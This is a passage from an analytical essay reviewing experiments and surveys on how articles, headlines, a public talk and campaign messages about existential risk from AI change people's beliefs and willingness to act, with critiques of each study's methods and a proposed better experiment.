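A further 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI, which the researchers called the "Doomsday" packet. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society, and the data fitted a change over 100,000 times better than no change. They also had less confidence in safety testing, with a ratio of about 37 to one. These ratios measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change. Despite the articles' subject, the evidence on whether readers' views about loss of control changed was again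 inconclusive.

The Doomsday results are weaker evidence than those from the main experiment because Hou and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers. They also asked different questions about loss of control and safety testing before and after the reading, always in the same order. If the later questions about safety testing led to gloomier answers, confidence would have seemed to fall whatever people had read. The question about society was the same both times, so that result is more convincing.

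### A social network for machines

News about real software might frighten people more than descriptions of how it works. Soon after the launch of Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, researchers randomly assigned 170 Americans to read one of two short articles. One described social media where AI agents talk to one another without people, and the other described uses of AI centred on human needs. According to *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media*, those who read about the agents saw AI as significantly more of an existential threat. The increase was mostly among heavy users of AI tools, and general anxiety about AI followed a similar pattern.

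"Significant" here means that chance is an unlikely explanation, not that the increase was large. Significant results from small experiments also tend to overstate the true effect. If each group had 85 people, the difference had to reach about 0.3 standard deviations to count as significant. A smaller true effect could have reached that threshold only if chance had enlarged it in this sample. The claim about heavy users is even less reliable because it depends on dividing each group again.

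The second article, about AI serving human needs, may have reassured its readers, which could explain part of the gap between the groups. A third group reading an article unrelated to AI, such as one about gardening, would have shown how much of the gap was due to fear.

The result about heavy users, if it holds up, fits a 2023 American poll in which frequent AI users worried more about the end of humanity than people who never used AI. In that case, familiarity with AI wouldn't protect people from the fear. Heavy users may find it easier to imagine what many agents could do together because they have seen what one can do. But they may also have been reacting to a false impression, since Li found that humans were behind most of Moltbook's alarming stories. An article that explained this might have frightened its readers less.

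### Headlines about extinction

Some critics of AI companies argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

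Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, about either the existential risks, the present harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group saw none. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content. People then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and without a correction about three would be expected to appear significant by chance.

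| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| The same (1 to 10) | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| The same (1 to 10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An increase of 0.28 would result if 28 in every 100 readers moved up one step and the rest stayed where they were. That is a noticeable effect for five headlines, but it is an effect on what people think AI could do. The capability question also mixed two ideas, since it asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem.

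The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after correction. The larger June experiment found a slight rise. Judging by its reported p-value, the June result is compatible with a true fall of at most about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. In June, people also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had seen.

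This is good evidence that readers can worry about both. It is less useful against critics who are concerned about politicians and funders, because a survey respondent can rate every danger as serious, but a parliament that spends its time on a law about superintelligence may have none left for one about biased software.

### Soares at Harvard

A live audience heard a much fuller warning on 11 March 2026, when Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A discussion of about 35 minutes followed, in which Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, put counterarguments to him, and then the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports answers from the 89 of roughly 180 attendees whose before and after surveys could be matched.

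Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band, which overstates the change because the bands were so wide. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of participants didn't change their answer.

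| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers changed their beliefs most, perhaps because the others had already taken the arguments into account. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance.

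This was not an experiment, because it had no comparable group that stayed away or heard a different speaker. The people who came had also chosen to attend an event about a book whose title predicts everyone's death. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Some of the audience may have felt that a higher number was the polite answer, though the survey was anonymous. Soares was also one of the two people who reported the result. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the possible social pressure. Their figures show that an interested audience can become more worried in an evening, but not how a random group of Americans would respond.

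### Convinced but inactive

Campaigners want people to act on the risk as well as believe in it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the strongest and weakest of four messages each time. Every message appeared more than 3,000 times in all.

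Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, weapons of mass destruction, then inequality and mental health, and finally existential risk. Existential risk ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the abstract overstates the result when it describes this theme as the weakest "across all demographics".

The method measures preferences rather than persuasion, so the weakest of the 18 messages might still persuade people who saw it alone. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people chose its messages as strongest and weakest about equally often. The team works for organisations that run campaigns or try to influence policy, so it has both practical experience of the question and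 an interest in the answer.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message. People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario of rapidly improving AI feels unrealistic. People also engage most readily with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through a machine takeover. The team acknowledges that it inferred these explanations from research on other subjects and has no direct evidence that they apply to AI.

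The first reason fits the other studies poorly, because Hoes and Gilardi's readers and Soares's audience both became more inclined to believe in the danger. The third is more plausible but has an exception in *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, which Trippenbach and colleagues themselves count as a success in rousing the public. They explain that its viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. They may be right, which would mean that a warning of extinction can work if people have seen a smaller version of the disaster.

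Another, simpler explanation is that raising people's estimate of the risk gives them more to fear, but no more reason to act if they still feel they have no influence over AI. A woman who hears Soares speak might raise her estimate from 30 to 50 per cent and go home with no idea what to do about the risk. She can't avoid superintelligence as she might avoid cigarettes, and one letter to her senator probably won't change the law. In the "Scary Robots" survey, most British respondents already thought they had no influence over AI.

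If this is correct, naming a danger that affects people more directly won't be enough either. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own jobs as a political issue. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme that won the message test could therefore lead people to retrain instead of taking political action.

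To find out what leads people to act, researchers would have to track what they do. Hoes and Gilardi partly did so by measuring whether participants would support or sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their main article doesn't report the results.

### Comparing the three versions

No published experiment appears to have compared transhumanist, religious and technical accounts of the same outcome. The closest is part of Field's (2025) survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which randomly assigned each expert one of four texts to read. Three were a technical argument by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us*, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, a control, was a Wired article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. The experts rated nine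 statements before and after reading, including "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". None of the texts was religious, and with about 28 readers each, the experiment could detect only large differences between them. The texts also differed in author, style and subject, so even a large difference could have had several causes.

A better experiment would take one story, such as the failed attempt to take back the ports and the power grid, and tell it as evolution, as prophecy and as an engineering failure. Three groups would each read one version, with the same events and length, and a fourth would read about something else. Half the readers of each version would learn that the machines were conscious and half that they felt nothing. Everyone would then say how likely the outcome was, whether it would be good and whether people could prevent it, and could send a real letter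 to a politician. The researchers would ask about religious belief beforehand and repeat the main questions a month later. With about 400 people in each of the four groups, they could reliably detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between any two. They would need many more people to test whether the prophecy frightened only believers.
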